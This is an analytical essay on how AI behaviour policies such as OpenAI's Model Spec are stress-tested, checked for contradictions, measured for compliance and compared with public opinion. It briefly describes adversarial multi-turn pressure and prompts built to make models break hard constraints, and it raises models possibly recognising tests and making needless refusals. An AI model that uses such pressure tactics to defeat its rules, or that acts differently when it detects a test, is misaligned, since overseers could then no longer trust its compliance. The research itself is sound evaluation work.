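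In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues from Anthropic, Thinking Machines Lab and elsewhere searched for cases that policies for model behaviour don't settle. They took random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models write requests that brought the two values in each pair into conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs.

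Twelve models answered more than 300,000 of these requests. Another model scored every answer on each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly favoured). This gave two standard deviations for each request, and the larger was the measure of disagreement. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement.

The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five broke it on the same request in 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, compared with 5.1% of requests where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly. If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that the rules allow. In some cases, the rules did conflict. Models were supposed to assume good intentions and also avoid helping with harm, but the Model Spec gave too little guidance on requests that could be either research or misuse.

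In other cases, both helpful and bare refusals passed because the policy didn't distinguish between them. For example, when a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused and passed, though some suggested legal ways to stay safe and others offered nothing.

The study used three language models as judges, and they often interpreted the policy differently. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.42. Among the requests with the most disagreement, all five OpenAI models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough. For example, when a homeschooling curriculum left out evolution, one judge passed it because it contained nothing false, and another failed it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate.

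*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) argues that disagreement between models is only indirect evidence of a bad policy. Models may differ because OpenAI trained them at different times or because one is more capable, and they may all resolve a real contradiction in the same way. Xie and colleagues therefore checked the text of the Model Spec directly. They split it into 405 rules, grouped related ones, and used a language model to look for situations in which no reply could satisfy two rules of equal authority. This search flagged 13 possible conflicts, and people confirmed five.

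In one confirmed conflict, a user asks the model to add comments to some code and return only the code. If the code contains a syntax error, one rule requires the model to leave it alone and another requires it to produce code that runs. OpenAI responded positively to the findings and began internal discussions. Nobody knows how many conflicts the method missed, but the five it found are few compared with the 70,000 disagreements. Vague wording and differences between the models probably explain far more of the disagreements than contradictions between rules do.

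### Testing compliance

Even a clear policy is useful only if the model follows it. Three tests from 2026 included GPT-4o and some version of the Model Spec:

- Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe OpenAI's own test of 596 mostly everyday prompts.
- *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* used an AI agent to put pressure on models over several turns.
- Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, wrote four prompts for each rule, from a direct request to an attempt to make the model break it. They reported separately on *hard constraints*, which are rules worded as "must" or "may not".

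| Test | What it counted | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guo and Wolfe | Prompts on which the model complied | 72% |
| *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* | Pressured conversations with no violation | 88.3% |
| Rhodes and Singer | Prompts on hard constraints with no violation | 63.8% |
| Rhodes and Singer | Hard constraints with no violation on any prompt | 29.3% |

A company could truthfully quote any of these figures, but none is the model's "real" compliance rate. Guo and Wolfe warn readers not to take absolute scores too seriously, because their prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such cases arise.

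Comparisons between models are more reliable. When Rhodes and Singer switched between three LLM judges, GPT-4o's violation rate on hard constraints ranged from 22.5% to 42.5%, but the models' ranking hardly changed. In OpenAI's test, later models scored between 80% and 89%. GPT-5 Thinking came first, though it was also the grader, and its two-point lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking could be due to chance. In the pressured conversations, the rate of violations of Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. The paper's results don't show whether the cause was training on the constitution, better training in general, or models recognising that they were being tested.

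A model can follow a policy well without being trained on it. Two Claude models violated OpenAI's hard constraints on about 19% of the prompts testing those constraints, roughly half GPT-4o's rate. Because GPT-4o predates the version of the Model Spec used in that test, Rhodes and Singer also tested the newer GPT-5.5 on half of the prompts. It violated the hard constraints less often than GPT-4o but more often than the Claude models.

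Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, wants developers to report compliance regularly, because a published policy may otherwise earn trust that the model doesn't deserve. He also warns that developers under pressure to show high compliance could make their rules vaguer or leave out the difficult ones. A model could easily comply with a rule such as "respond appropriately", but users would learn almost nothing from the result.

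### Asking the public

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the Model Spec with public opinion. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four replies, explained their choices and wrote their own grading criteria. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec.

People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were over political, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If the 80% refers to pairs of replies, random ranking would have scored 50%. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had been trained on human preference data, which may have biased how it applied the rules towards what people like. The figure therefore probably overstates how well the written rules match public opinion.

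OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some and set others aside. It didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them. All participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the US. They also judged each reply in isolation, but someone might reasonably prefer a persuasive political message in one conversation and still object to a system that writes millions of them. OpenAI published the data, so other researchers can look for groups whose views differ from the average.

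### Who may set the acceptable risk?

Someone has to decide how much weight each harm gets in the formula. That decision may belong to someone other than the person who forecasts the harm, because being good at forecasting doesn't give a person the right to decide how much harm others should bear.

Developers now do most of both. They know their models and can change a policy within days, but they also profit from the product and are unelected. Pourdavood points out in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* that a policy written by one group may carry that group's culture into the model. The legal publication Lawfare asks which outsiders may have a role in shaping Claude's constitution. Developers can answer that a product needs some default before anyone can use it, and that a published policy gives critics something to test. This is a reasonable defence of publishing a policy, but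 publication gives outsiders no power to change it.

Legislatures have the democratic authority that companies lack, but their laws seldom specify what a model should reply. Rhodes and Singer had three models judge which rules an AI system could follow or break in a single reply or action. By the models' majority vote, 68% of the rules in developers' policies met this test, compared with 32% in laws on AI transparency and 25% in financial conduct rules. Most legal duties apply to companies instead. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI.

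Law can still control behaviour indirectly. According to Chan, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to submit their behaviour policies to the AI Office. A privacy law could likewise restrict when an employer may give out home addresses, while leaving HR to write the assistant's reply.

Expert panels are the natural choice for forecasting harm. A security researcher can estimate how often attackers would misuse a piece of code, but this doesn't entitle her to decide how many honest students a model should turn away. The DICES experts would have set a stricter standard than most of the raters wanted. Experts could reply that the harm from refusing is also partly a factual question, since a doctor knows better than most people what happens to patients who don't get urgent advice. That is a good reason to have experts inform the decision but a weaker reason to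 let them make it alone, especially as physicians often disagree about HealthBench replies.

Public deliberation would give the decision to the people who live with the results. Most of them have little time to study rare risks, though, and a majority may accept a danger that falls mainly on a minority. A well-run panel can reduce both problems by giving its members time and evidence, and by hearing from people who have suffered the harm. A panel would be too slow to judge individual replies, but it could decide how many needless refusals to accept to prevent one serious injury.

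Letting users choose avoids the need for a single answer. OpenAI offers some personalisation because it doubts that one set of behaviours will suit everyone. But the person who chooses may not be the person at risk. A man who asks for a colleague's address to send flowers can't accept the risk of harassment on the colleague's behalf. HR could give the colleague that choice by asking all employees in advance whether the assistant may share their addresses. Developers can let adults make only the choices whose risks they bear themselves, such as how graphic a war story should be, although they can't always tell who is an adult or who is in crisis.
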